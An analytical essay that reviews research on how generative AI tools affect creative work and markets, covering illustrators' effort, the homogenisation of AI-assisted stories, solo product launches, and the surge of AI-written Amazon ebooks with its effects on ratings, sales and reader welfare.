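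Music buyers seem to have coped with the larger number of releases. In *Digitization and the Quality of New Media Products*, Waldfogel (2015) says that more releases help consumers "if they can sift through the offerings", and points to internet radio and online reviewers as new ways to do it. Aguiar and Waldfogel report that independent labels and new artists came to account for a growing share of the best-selling music, which suggests that listeners were finding their songs.

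But sales are an imperfect guide to which songs are best. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up a music site where 14,341 people could download songs they had never heard of. Only some could see what earlier visitors had chosen. Stronger influence from other people's choices made the songs' success more unequal and less predictable. Some of what looks like unpredictable quality is therefore luck in who clicked first, and more chances to get lucky don't produce better songs. The best songs rarely did badly, though, which is more encouraging for the case that cheap generation raises quality.

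How much buyers gain also depends on how long they need to judge a work. They can judge a picture in a second and a song in perhaps half a minute, but a novel can take hours and a long game even longer, so buyers of novels and games rely much more on other people having tried them first. In an online image marketplace, Goldberg and Lam (2025) found that the arrival of AI raised the quality and variety of the images both offered and bought, though it also crowded out images made without AI. Monthly book releases tripled in three years, yet Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books increased the benefit to readers only modestly.

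## What AI tools do to one creator's work

If new titles don't replace old ones, the best work in a shop can get worse only if good makers quit or start doing worse work. So it matters how AI tools change an individual creator's work. Researchers study this by comparing the same people's work with and without the tool, or by assigning the tool at random, because people who use AI may have differed from those who don't even before they started using it.

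### Artists who stopped sooner

In *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) recorded 219 professional and student artists at work. The artists were about 23 on average, and only about a quarter had ever worked full-time in art or design. Each made two illustrations for passages from well-known novels, with up to 150 minutes per illustration.

Everyone made the first picture without AI. For the second, 168 of them could use Tiamat, an image generator comparable to Midjourney, and about four in five did. The other 51 worked without AI again, so comparing the two groups separates the effect of the tool from practice or tiredness. Everyone earned 100 yuan, and the best pictures won prizes of up to 10,000 yuan.

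The researchers took a snapshot of each picture every 15 minutes from the recordings. At least five expert judges scored each snapshot and finished picture from 0 to 100, without knowing who had made it or whether AI was involved. The usable recordings, from 146 artists, show how quality rose with time.

Artists reached an average score of 53 in 15 minutes with AI and in an hour without it. Progress with AI then slowed sharply. After about an hour, another 15 minutes with AI brought no measurable improvement, while hand-made pictures kept getting better for about two hours. Among artists who worked the full 150 minutes, quality did not differ significantly between the two methods.

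Access to AI cut the average time artists spent on a picture by 24 minutes, and 77% spent less time on the picture they made with AI available. Most had worked close to the time limit on their first picture, but many finished the second at around one hour, when the gains in quality ran out. Artists don't seem to have become less willing to work for quality; the gains just became small sooner with AI. With or without AI, a 10-point smaller gain in the last quarter of an hour made an artist about 3 percentage points more likely to stop.

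Chen and colleagues emphasise that 36% of the artists scored lower on the second picture than on the first, and that most of these had also spent less time on it. But about half would score lower the second time even if the tool made no difference, because two pictures by one person rarely get the same score. The 36% is therefore not the share whom AI harmed. The average score rose by 0.15 standard deviations, which is too little to distinguish from chance. There were also fewer poor pictures and more very good ones. The paper's subtitle, "GenAI's Mediocrity Trap", is harsher than these results warrant.

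The tool narrowed the differences between artists. In the group without AI, people who did well on the first picture tended to do well on the second (a correlation of 0.43). Among AI users the correlation was only 0.13. Chen and colleagues think this is because the tool did much of the drawing, so the quality of the picture depended on the artist's idea.

### Why stopping early can make sense

An artist can make worse pictures with a better tool without making any mistake. The table uses invented scores.

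| Minutes worked | By hand | Gain from the last half hour | With AI | Gain from the last half hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| 60 | 50 | 20 | 70 | 10 |
| 90 | 64 | 14 | 74 | 4 |
| 120 | 74 | 10 | 78 | 4 |
| 150 | 80 | 6 | 82 | 4 |

Suppose the artist works another half hour only if it adds at least 5 points. By hand, every half hour adds at least that much, so she works to the end and scores 80. With AI, the third half hour adds only 4 points, so she stops after an hour at 70. For any given amount of time, the picture scores higher with AI, but her finished picture is 10 points worse.

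The quick AI picture still leaves her better off. If each half hour of effort takes away 5 points, she ends up with 55 for the picture made by hand (80 minus 25) and 60 for the quick AI picture (70 minus 10). Continuing with AI to the end would have left her with 57. She can also make five quick AI pictures in the time two took by hand, which is one way a shop fills up with passable work.

If a client pays enough for the best work to make 3 more points worth another half hour, she works the full time with AI and scores 82, which is better than she could do by hand. Whether the tool improves her pictures therefore depends on what an extra point is worth to her. The illustrators could win a large prize for a few more points, but an author who is paid by Kindle+ for pages read and believes the algorithm favours monthly releases has much less reason to spend another week on a draft that readers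 will already finish.

Chen and colleagues call the flattening a "mathematical inevitability", but it is inevitable only if excellent work takes as long as it did before. A tool that also sped up the final improvements would raise the right-hand end of the curve as well as the left.

### Stories that score better and look more alike

Most later research on writing with AI builds on an experiment in Doshi and Hauser's *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024). They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and some could ask for up to five such ideas. Another 600 people then rated the stories.

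Stories by writers who could get five ideas from AI scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, roughly meaning their suitability for readers and publishers. The gains went mainly to less creative writers. Before writing, everyone took a short test of verbal creativity that asked them to list ten words as different from one another as possible. With five ideas available, low scorers' stories rated 10.7% higher for novelty and up to 26.6% higher for how well written they were. This put them level with the high scorers, who gained almost nothing from the ideas.

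Doshi and Hauser measured how similar the stories were with software that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that similar texts get similar lists. On a 100-point scale, stories written with access to one AI idea were 0.87 points more similar to the rest of their group than stories written without AI were to theirs. That difference is about a tenth of the range of scores among stories written without AI, which was only about 8 points. The writers could not earn a bonus for a good or unusual story, so they had little reason to move far from the idea they were given.

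*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants, mostly using models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation. People working with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on creative tasks, so a typical person with AI would outscore about 61% of people without it. Their ideas were much less diverse, by 0.86 standard deviations, though that figure comes from only six comparisons.

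Later experiments mostly find the same trade-off, and it grows when the model does more of the writing. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divided story writing into six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. Stories averaged 4.35 out of 7 for creativity when a different person handled each stage, and 5.10 when GPT-4 Turbo handled all six. But the human stories scored 0.53 on a measure of how much stories from the same prompt differed, while the AI stories scored 0.19. Two AI stories produced separately both featured a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter. The human creativity score may underestimate indie authors, because few novelists hand their draft to a stranger at every stage.

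The loss of variety also depends on how many people use the same tool. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, express this with a simple formula. If a share x of makers use AI, the average difference between two works picked at random is

(1 − x)²H + x²A + 2x(1 − x)M

where H is the average difference between two human works, A is the difference between two works made with AI, and M is the difference between one of each. Suppose H and M are both 100 and A is 50. When 20% of makers use AI, variety falls only from 100 to 98. At 50% it is 87.5, at 80% it is 68, and when everyone uses AI it is 50. The first users do very little damage because most of their neighbours are still working by hand. If AI work is unlike anything people make on their own, so that M is above 100, a few users even make the shop more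 varied.

### Who has the idea and who writes it

Nguyen and colleagues compared several ways of dividing work between people and AI, using very short stories and answers to puzzles such as why stars might be vanishing from the sky. Copying the AI's answer raised quality the most but also reduced variety the most. When the AI only suggested ideas and people wrote the final text, the stories were slightly less varied than those written without AI, while the puzzle answers were more varied.

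A repeat of the puzzle task used GPT-5.4, a newer model, and let people decide whether to accept help. When offered a finished answer, half accepted. Average quality in that group was 24% higher than among people working without AI, and variety was 16% lower. When the AI offered only ideas, two-thirds accepted, variety was 5% higher and quality was 5% lower. So the newer model still made people's answers more alike when they could use its words, but not when it gave them only suggestions.

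Doshi and Hauser's writers also received only ideas, which may help explain why their similarity effect was fairly small. The ideas were new to each writer but similar across writers, so they helped each story while making the collection less varied. This suggests that giving writers more varied ideas could help. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), writers received plot ideas from an AI playing a range of characters, which helped keep their stories varied. Nguyen and colleagues also got more variety in most settings by using five models and many personas.

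Planning seems to be the most valuable stage to leave to a person. When Li and colleagues put one human into an otherwise automated writing process, a human planner made the stories more varied without making them less creative, and the added variety remained after the AI rewrote them. A human reviser also added variety but lowered the creativity scores. Coral Hart works in a similar way to the human planner, creating the concept, characters and outline herself and having AI write the draft.

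*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (Hosanagar and Ahn, 2026) comes closest to directly testing the same person with and without AI. In the experiment, 285 students wrote a 1,000-word story alone and then another the next day with ChatGPT 3.5. One group could only approve or reject the AI's proposals, a second did their own planning and left the writing to the AI, and a third worked with the AI throughout.

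Students who only approved the AI's work produced less interesting stories than they had written on their own, with ratings falling from 4.96 to 4.72 out of 7. The drop is only just statistically significant, and tiredness could be part of it because everyone used AI on the second day. The gap between the groups is less likely to be due to chance or tiredness, because the researchers assigned students to them at random. The change in overall quality was 0.43 points worse for students who only approved than for those who worked alongside the AI, and students who had written well on the first day lost the most from only approving. The groups took about the same time, so doing the creative part themselves didn't slow the students down.

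In all three groups, the stories students wrote with AI were more alike than the ones they had written alone. The average similarity was 0.65 without AI, 0.71 when students planned, 0.74 when they worked alongside the AI and 0.78 when they only approved its output.

AI may affect pictures differently. Chen and colleagues found no rise in similarity among their illustrations, but they measured it by having a model describe each picture in one sentence and comparing the sentences. That would miss a shared style, and everyone illustrating a passage was already working from the same text. *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* finds that, after the free image model Stable Diffusion appeared, artists outside the laboratory who took up AI contributed new ideas faster than those who didn't. However, the artists chose whether to use AI, and adventurous people may have been quicker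 to try it.

### Solo makers on Product Hunt

The experiments last a few hours and involve work that nobody plans to sell. Kim, Kang and Song (2026) study products that people released in *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*. They collected data on 160,143 launches from April 2020 to July 2025 on Product Hunt, a website where makers present new apps and online tools and users vote for them. They compare launches before and after the release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and launches by one maker with launches by two or more.

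The number of launches rose from 29,326 in 2022 to 41,169 in 2023, and was on track to double its 2022 level by 2025. Solo launches grew faster than team launches, by about 10% in 2023, 23% in 2024 and 86% in 2025, relative to 2022. Most of this gap opened more than two years after ChatGPT appeared, so later tools that write whole programs probably explain more of it than the original chatbot. The solo share grew most in fields that teams used to dominate, such as financial technology and subscription software for businesses.

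Many of these launches look like quick experiments. The share of solo products with no update within a year rose from 95.1% to 97%, though it started too high to rise much. Solo products also had rarer combinations of category tags, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign that makers were exploring more unusual ideas. But the tags describe what a product is for, and an ordinary app could have an unusual combination.

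Teams' share of the daily top ten rose from 50% to 53%, with most of the gain going to teams of four or more. Their share of all launches fell, but it is unclear by how much. Kim and colleagues report a drop of two percentage points in their text but a drop from 34% to 19% in a table. The smaller drop fits better with their monthly counts, in which teams made about 21% of launches before ChatGPT.

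Kim and colleagues think teams lead because good products need the combined judgment and experience of several people, which a model can't supply. Their data don't test this. Teams have the same AI tools as solo makers, and they may also have more friends to vote for them, more money for a launch, and someone to answer comments, which count towards the ranking. Any of these could help a team of five more than a team of two.

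The top-ten ranking, like any ranking, can't show whether anyone's work got better or worse. If thousands of people who would never have launched anything now launch weekend projects, the typical solo product may get worse even though every maker is doing better than before. Solo makers still took 45% of the top-ten places, down from 49%, a large share for people working without a partner.

### What better models would change

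The writing experiments used models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.4, and the illustrators used a tool from the summer of 2024, all older than the model Willison used for his games. Hosanagar and Ahn expect their results on speed and quality to shift as models improve. They expect their results on satisfaction to hold up better, because people want to feel that a piece of work is theirs. Students who only approved the AI's output expressed less pride in it, and one was "far from proud of" the result. An indie maker who works mainly for enjoyment may care more about that pride than about the score.

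Better models could remove the loss of quality for some artists without removing the reason to stop early. In the invented example, suppose a new tool reaches 85 in the first half hour and adds one point in each half hour after that. The artist stops after 30 minutes with a better picture than the 80 she could make by hand. But an artist who could reach 95 by hand would also do best for herself by stopping at 85, so the loss would then affect the most skilled people.

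Whether AI will make work more alike is harder to predict. A better model could offer a wider range of ideas, but if millions of people accept its first answer, they will still get similar work. The maker's incentives seem to matter as well as the model. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports an experiment that asked 200 people to write a short story and 400 to write a sales pitch for a digital camera. Half could use GPT-5-mini as they liked. Some could earn a bonus for originality, and the others for technical quality.

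The AI's first drafts were very alike, and many of the stories opened with the narrator waking up. People then changed them a good deal. The first drafts were on average 43% more alike than the finished texts. On most measures, though, the finished texts were still more alike than those written without AI.

In the sales pitches, people with AI who were competing on originality produced more varied work on six of seven measures than those competing on technical quality. A median of 67% of their three-word phrases came from the AI's text, compared with 87% for the technical-quality group. Their technical quality was slightly lower. In the stories, the difference in variety was in the same direction but too small to be sure of, perhaps because that study had half as many people. Even with the originality bonus, AI users' work was still less varied than that of people writing alone.

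The people who leaned on the AI most heavily were the ones with the most experience of using it.

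## Whether more new books means more good books

Experiments can test how a tool affects one person's story, but not how its use by thousands of people changes what readers find in a shop. The fullest evidence on that comes from a study of Amazon ebooks by Reimers and Waldfogel, who published the first version in January 2026 and have since revised it heavily. Every version has found that many more books came out, that the average new book attracted fewer readers, and that the most popular new books were no more popular than before. The versions differ greatly in their estimates of how much readers gained.

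### Counting the new books

Reimers and Waldfogel searched Amazon's store for English-language ebooks by month and category and recorded the number of results. Monthly releases stayed near 100,000 from 2020 to mid-2022 and passed 300,000 in late 2025. Their full-year count rose less, from 1.29 million new ebooks in 2022 to 3.08 million in 2025, or 2.4 times as many.

Growth varied widely by subject. From the busiest month of 2022 to the busiest month of 2025, releases of travel books rose 9.1-fold, sports and outdoors 6.9-fold, romance 3.1-fold, and literature and fiction only 1.3-fold. Releases of education books fell slightly. According to FlowingData's *Generated book slop* (2026), the two economists had expected romance to attract the most AI but found that nonfiction did. Some of the growth in travel books may be a recovery from the pandemic.

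Amazon disputes the overall figure. According to FlowingData, the company said in an article by the New York Times journalist Kashmir Hill that its own data showed less growth, but it declined to release the numbers. The search counts are rough. Amazon rounds large results to the nearest 10,000, so for the seven biggest categories Reimers and Waldfogel added up the counts for 148 subcategories instead. They also left May 2024 out of their monthly chart because the searches returned oddly large numbers. If Amazon had already deleted many junk titles from 2023 by the time they searched, the later surge would look steeper than it was.

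Official registrations show no surge in new books. The number of new ISBNs, the book trade's standard identifiers, fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024. US copyright registrations for written works rose only from 152,000 in 2020 to 156,000 in 2024. But self-publishers often skip both steps, and these counts stop before 2025, when Amazon's listings grew fastest. The registrations and Amazon's listings are compatible if nearly all the growth is in self-published ebooks. In Justified Posteriors' *The Economics of Book Slop*, a podcast on the January version, the economist Andrey Fradkin points out that the looser the definition of a book, the bigger the increase.

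Some of the new output is clearly of no use to readers. For part of their work, Reimers and Waldfogel collected all of the roughly 479,000 ebooks released from 2008 to 2025 in eight small subcategories, including romantasy, world history and US travel. The tenth most prolific author in this collection released about 20 books a year until 2022 and more than 100 in 2025. Thirty-six authors who started in 2024 or 2025 already had at least 50 books each. One was the author with 456 titles and 37 ratings. The other 35 had at least 1,750 books between them and no ratings.

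### Comparing a new book with an old one

To judge how well books did, Reimers and Waldfogel randomly sampled about 160 books a month from each of Amazon's 30 categories, from 2020 to 2025. The sample had 333,224 books in the January version of the paper and 331,360 in the May revision. Small categories contribute as many books as large ones, so Reimers and Waldfogel weight each book by the number of releases it represents. A sampled book counts for ten if its category had 1,600 releases that month, and for 100 if it had 16,000.

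They also adjust each book's number of ratings for its age. For the May revision, they counted ratings on February 6 and April 5, 2026, and worked out how fast ratings grow at each age. They then projected each book's ratings to 72 months after release (60 months in the January version). For example, if a four-month-old book has 10 ratings, and ratings typically grow by 50%, 20% and 10% over the next three periods and then stop growing, the projection is 10 × 1.5 × 1.2 × 1.1, or about 20 ratings.

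Fewer than half of the sampled books had any ratings, and multiplying zero ratings by a growth rate still gives zero. For unrated books, Reimers and Waldfogel instead use the chance that an unrated book of the same age picks up ratings. If 5% of unrated books of a given age get ratings between the two counts, averaging two each, every unrated book of that age starts with 0.1 ratings.

The method assumes that this year's books will gain ratings at the pace that older books are gaining them now. If AI-written books lose readers' interest faster, it overestimates how many ratings the newest releases will get. For a book released in December 2025, most of the final number is projected.

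Ratings also have to stand in for sales. Reimers and Waldfogel checked this against daily sales estimates for 2017 to 2022 from the data company Bookstat. The correlation between log ratings and log sales was nearly 0.4 a month after release and reached 0.6 after about seven months. These correlations are strong enough for comparing large groups of books, but not for judging a single title. The Bookstat data cover only books that sell reasonably well, and they end before ChatGPT appeared.

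The January version also gives a rule for converting ratings into sales. A book with one rating has sold about 31 copies, and one with 100 ratings has sold about 680. So 100 times the ratings means only about 22 times the sales.

### What happened to the average and to the top

The typical new book's projected ratings held steady from 2020 to early 2022 and then fell. The timing is consistent with AI being the cause, but other things could have changed in the same years, such as how often readers leave ratings. Reimers and Waldfogel therefore use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a strongly affected group with the change in a less affected one.

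Suppose travel books fall from an average of 20 ratings to 8, while cookery books, where releases grew much less, fall from 20 to 16. Travel lost 12 ratings and cookery lost 4, so only the difference of 8 is attributed to travel's extra growth in releases. The study makes the same comparison each month between the fastest-growing quarter of categories and the rest, and finds that average use fell further where releases grew faster.

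The comparison is fair only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without AI, which is doubtful for travel books after a pandemic. It probably also understates AI's total effect, because AI reached the slower-growing categories too.

Another test in the May revision uses the number of releases directly. When a category's monthly releases doubled, the typical book's projected ratings fell by about 35%, but ratings at a given rank rose. Beyond about 600th place in a month's releases, a doubling went with about 2.3 times as many ratings at the same rank.

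The January version found no improvement among the 100 most-rated new books in each category each month, but it found better books in roughly the next thousand ranks. The May revision found no improvement in the top 200. Grouping may partly explain the difference, because the earlier version sorted the ranks into hundreds and the later one into two hundreds.

The median book ranked 100th for its month and category sells 686 copies over five years, or about 11 a month. The median book ranked 1,000th sells 57, or about one a month. These figures include some borrowing through Kindle Unlimited, now Kindle+. The increase in new books has therefore improved the books that a few dozen or a few hundred people read, while the books that thousands read are about as popular as before, as the bell-curve arithmetic also suggested.

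The random sample includes few of the top-ranked books in large categories. In a category with 10,000 new books a month, a random sample of 160 includes fewer than two of the top 100 on average. To address this, Reimers and Waldfogel in January collected 263,872 more books at fixed places in the rankings, and got very similar results.

It is still unclear why so many extra attempts produced no better hits. Seth Benzell, Fradkin's podcast co-host, has a hunch that AI-written books don't vary enough for any of them to be truly great. Timing may also be part of the reason, since few of the books from 2023, when the tools were weakest, were likely to become hits.

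### Finding AI text in a preview

Falling averages in fast-growing categories are only indirect evidence about AI. For the May revision, Reimers and Waldfogel took 48,193 books from their sample, fetched a 1,000-word preview of each from Amazon, and ran it through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates how much of a text AI wrote. They count a book as an AI book unless Pangram rates the preview fully human. Pangram rated only about 5% of previews as part human and part AI.

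AI detectors have a poor reputation, mostly because people use them to accuse individuals. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2026), a commentary on a study of research papers, explains that a detector can be too unreliable to judge one student's essay but still useful for estimating how common AI is in a large population. Suppose a detector misses one AI book in ten and wrongly flags one human book in 100. If 58% of books contain AI text, it will flag about 53% of all books. That error is tolerable in an estimate of the total, but not for a novelist whose book is wrongly flagged.

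Hardly anyone was writing books with AI before 2023, so previews from then show how often Pangram mistakes human writing for AI. It flagged almost none of 9,923 such previews. The growth in releases gives a second check. If people had kept writing as many books by hand as in 2022, and AI accounted for all the growth since, AI's share would be fairly close to the last column here.

| Year | New ebooks | Share with detected AI text | Share if all growth since 2022 were AI |
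|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23% | 27% |
| 2024 | 1.84 million | 34% | 30% |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 53% | 58% |

The finding that over half of 2025's new ebooks contain AI text is probably about right. The monthly share passed 60% before the end of the year.

Pangram classifies each book by its first 1,000 words, so a novel with a human-written opening and AI-generated later chapters counts as human, and a human-written book with an AI-generated introduction counts as AI. A careful author's AI-drafted book counts as AI if it still reads that way. Pangram also analyzes only text. Comics and children's books had the lowest AI shares of the 30 categories, but they are the most likely to contain AI-generated pictures.

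The AI books that Pangram misses also affect the comparison of quality. If it missed them at random, counting them as human would make human books look slightly worse and narrow the gap. But it probably misses the most carefully edited ones, in which case the AI books it catches are worse than AI books in general. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes another study that used Pangram, on 14,419 self-published genre books, so agreement between the two studies can't rule out a flaw in the detector.

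### Weak tools or weak authors

Books with detected AI text released from 2023 to 2025 were projected to get 61% fewer ratings than other books from the same category and month. They averaged 4.2 stars, compared with nearly 4.5 for the other books, and cost about half as much. Readers of AI books might be less likely to leave ratings, so Reimers and Waldfogel also compared sales ranks on one day in April 2026. AI books ranked worse on that measure too.

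This doesn't mean that using AI reduces a book's readership by 61%. Suppose Anna writes two books by hand, which get 100 ratings each, and one with AI, which gets 70. Ben, a beginner, writes three books with AI that get 10 each. The AI books average 25 ratings and the others 100, a gap of 75%. But Anna's AI book got only 30% fewer ratings than her others, and we can't tell from Ben's books how well he would have done by hand. The rest of the gap is selection, meaning it comes from who chose to use AI.

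Reimers and Waldfogel make Anna's comparison on a large scale. They ran 9,120 books from the eight subcategories, by over 6,000 authors, through Pangram, aiming to cover everything each author released from 2023 to 2025. Authors who had published nothing before 2023 used AI in more than 40% of their books, compared with about 10% for established authors. More successful established authors used it less. The table shows how many fewer projected ratings AI books had.

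| Year | AI books against all others | AI books against the same author's others | The same, allowing for the author's practice with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 89% fewer | 35% fewer | 35% fewer |
| 2024 | 84% fewer | 30% fewer | 31% fewer |
| 2025 | 78% fewer | 29% fewer | 33% fewer |

Comparing authors with themselves removes 60 to 65% of the gap, so most of the difference comes from weaker or newer authors taking up AI. Reimers and Waldfogel's numbers hardly support their other conclusion, that the remaining penalty is shrinking as the technology improves. The same-author gap for 2025 could plausibly be between about 8% and 45%, so a fall from 35% to 29% means little, and that fall nearly disappears in the last column. The overall gap did narrow, from 89% to 78%, but better authors starting to use AI would explain that at least as well as better models would.

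Even the same-author gap may not be caused by AI. An author might use AI for a quick side project and write the book she cares about without it, in which case the AI book would have done worse anyway. The sample also leaves out anyone with more than ten books, which removes the most prolific AI users, including anyone who publishes on the scale of Coral Hart.

Critics need evidence that good authors are quitting or doing worse work, but the study's evidence so far contradicts this. Excluding AI books, there were 1.29 million new ebooks in 2022, 1.35 million in 2023, 1.22 million in 2024 and 1.45 million in 2025. These human-written books were also about as widely read as before. From 2024 onwards, established authors released more than past patterns would predict, after Reimers and Waldfogel adjust for authors slowing down as their careers go on. The latest abstract of *AI and the Quantity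 and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) adds that these authors' output without AI has stayed stable.

Images seem to have followed a different pattern, since Goldberg and Lam found crowding out in the marketplace they studied. But they counted images and did not follow individual artists, so part of the fall could be artists switching to AI, as Reimers and Waldfogel suggested in January. The book data have a similar limitation. They track the combined output of everyone who debuted in the same month, so a few authors who doubled their output could hide several who stopped.

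### What readers gained

Reimers and Waldfogel estimate consumer surplus with a nested logit, a standard model of how people choose among products. Each person picks either one of the year's new books or something else, such as an older book or a film. They infer each book's appeal from how many people read it. The new books form a "nest", and a number called σ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly someone whose favourite new book is missing tends to pick another new book instead of something else. At 0, new books are no closer substitutes for each other than for anything else. As σ approaches 1, one new book will do almost as well as another.

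To find what AI added, they delete the AI books from a year's releases and recalculate. In a market where most people choose something else, the model's formula reduces to something quite simple. If AI books make up a share a of all the use that new books get, the gain from having them is approximately

(1 − a)^−(1 − σ) − 1

Working backwards from the published gains gives the shares of use in the middle column below. These shares also reproduce the study's results for other values of σ almost exactly.

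| Year | AI share of new titles | AI share of the use of new titles (implied) | Gain in consumer surplus (σ = 0.443) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 23% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 2024 | 34% | 5.6% | 3.3% |
| 2025 | 53% | 12% | 7.2% |

On the podcast, Fradkin distinguishes between the average book made and the average book read. More than half of the new titles in 2025 contained AI text, but they attracted about an eighth of the readers. That share was about 15 times as large as in 2023.

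The 7.2% gain depends on σ, which Reimers and Waldfogel took from their own 2021 research on reviews. The gain would be 9.8% with σ at 0.25 and 3.2% with σ at 0.75. Aguiar and Waldfogel's music study used about 0.75. If AI books resemble each other as closely as AI stories did in the experiments, a higher σ seems more suitable, and the gain would be nearer 3%.

Treating ratings as sales pushes the estimate the other way. By the January conversion rule, sales differ much less between popular and obscure books than ratings do, so AI books probably have a larger share of sales than of ratings. The model also assumes that none of the AI books would have existed without AI. Some established authors would surely have written theirs without it, so readers would have lost less than the model estimates.

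The gain applies only to readers' benefit from that year's new ebooks, and most people have plenty of older ones to read. If 2025's releases made up a fifth of all ebook reading, AI books would account for about 2.4% of the total, and the gain would be about 1.3%.

The calculation also omits readers' time. Timothy Taylor's *How Is AI Affecting the Quantity and Quality of New Books* (Conversable Economist, 2026) calls the extra choice a modest social gain, provided people can easily ignore the poor books. Taylor reads a lot of mysteries, many of them middling, and thinks AI could have improved some. Star ratings help readers choose, but a reader would struggle to see the difference between 4.2 and 4.5 stars, and most AI books have few ratings or none.

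### Why the estimate fell

In January, Reimers and Waldfogel wrote that AI could raise the surplus from books "by a quarter to a half" in steady state. By May, their headline figure was 7% for 2025. The first figure is a long-run estimate and the second covers a single year, so comparing them directly exaggerates the fall.

The January calculation compared two hypothetical markets. In the first, every book on sale came from the market of 2020 to 2022. In the second, every book came from the market of 2023 to 2025, which included both human-written and AI books. With equal numbers of books, readers would have been 13% worse off in the second market because the average book was less appealing. With the numbers actually released, 3.6 million in the first period and 6.7 million in the second, they would have been 21% better off. Doubling the old number gave a gain of 24%, and tripling it gave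 53%. These are steady-state figures, which assume that the new rate continues until it has produced every book on sale. The 53% also assumes that the pace of the busiest months would last.

The May revision estimates what AI books added in 2025 by comparing that year's new books with and without them. The human-written books are the same in both cases.

| Version | What it compares | Gain to readers |
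|---|---|---|
| Reimers and Waldfogel, January | All books from 2023–25 against all books from 2020–22 | 21%, or 53% if releases tripled |
| NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary dated May 1 | The same | About 5%, or about 10% if releases tripled |
| Reimers and Waldfogel, May revision | 2025's new books with and without AI books | 7% |
| Reimers and Waldfogel, current abstract | AI books' effect, with no figure | "only modestly" |

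The change of question doesn't fully explain the smaller gains. The summary from the NBER, the US research body that circulates the paper, uses the January comparison, yet its gains are only a fifth to a quarter as large. It keeps the 13% loss at equal numbers and gives no reason for the drop in the other figures. The smaller figures fit the May results better. The yearly gains for 2023, 2024 and 2025 average 3.6%, which is close to the 5% for the whole period and far below 21%. If human-written books held steady and AI books drew only a small share of readers, it is hard to see where a 21% gain could have come from. The January range is best set aside, though people who read only the first version will keep quoting it.

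The current abstract also replaces "Quality" in earlier titles with "Usage", and the May abstract's "modest-quality books" with "modestly used" ones. In May, Reimers and Waldfogel had defined quality as whatever leads people to buy a book. The new wording is more accurate because the measure counts a book's ratings, whether they give one star or five, so even a furious review from someone who bought a sham biography by mistake makes the book look better.

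Reimers and Waldfogel think the lack of any effect at the top suggests a limit on how much AI can help with work that critics admire. Their data provide little evidence for or against such a limit, because a poetry collection that wins a prize and finds 40 readers would rank among the middling books, whether a person or AI wrote it.

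## Whether makers who avoid AI lose sales

People kept writing books without AI through 2025, and readers rated those books about as often as before, according to Reimers and Waldfogel. These findings don't show how much these writers earned. A writer can keep publishing for a while even as their income falls.

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, had better sales data. One of the five biggest publishers gave them daily sales records for about 500,000 ebooks, which make up at least 95% of the copies Amazon sells. They conclude that AI novels have cut into the sales of authors who don't use AI. They have strong evidence on how AI novels sell, but weaker evidence that those sales came at other authors' expense.

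### How novels with AI text sell

Chakrabarty and colleagues studied self-published genre fiction, about 60% of it romance, released between January 2023 and March 2026. They dropped every title that never ranked among Amazon's top 1.5 million sellers and drew a random sample from the rest, which left 14,419 books with usable sales records. They got each book's full text from its author, a library or Amazon, and ran it through the AI detector Pangram chapter by chapter. They sorted the books into three bands by the share of passages that Pangram flagged. The table covers each book's pre-orders and first 90 days on sale.

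| Share of text flagged as AI | Share of titles | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

Books that Chakrabarty and colleagues classify as having substantial AI text sold on average about half as many copies as books with none. Reimers and Waldfogel found a larger gap, 61%, but they counted ratings, which vary more than sales, and included books that hardly anyone bought.

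Sales fall as the share of AI text rises. Books with 25% to 50% of their text flagged as AI sold 84% as many copies as the average book in the sample, and those with more than half flagged sold 53% as many. Books with substantial AI text are also less common among the best-selling 5% of the sample, making up 10% of that group.

The boundary between books with no AI text and books with a little is less reliable, because one flagged passage moves a book into the middle band. Pangram's maker reports that the detector wrongly flags 0.04% of human texts. If that rate applied to each passage, about 8% of entirely human novels with 200 passages would land in the middle band by mistake.

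Books with substantial AI text accounted for almost none of the sample's sales in early 2023 and about 20% by the second quarter of 2026. The share for books with no AI text fell from nearly 100% to about 60%. These figures cover only books published since 2023. Older novels still sell and compete for the same readers, so the AI share of all genre fiction sales must be smaller.

The most successful of these books brought in $643,000 in a year on 80,431 copies, and the top author name brought in $1.7 million from eight titles, before Amazon's cut. Eight books averaging more than $200,000 each look like ordinary success with readers, although Chakrabarty and colleagues say that AI reshaped the market through scale and not quality. Publishing large numbers of books pays less reliably. Krass, in *AI-Assisted Writing*, describes a man with 445 ChatGPT-written books on Amazon, some of which have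 never sold a copy. Among the 824 author names that Chakrabarty and colleagues could follow after a first book with substantial AI text, only 311 went on to publish more books a month than before.

### Growth from an almost empty shelf

In the study, the number of released books grew 38.3-fold from the first quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, while the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold and quarterly revenue grew only 8.9-fold.

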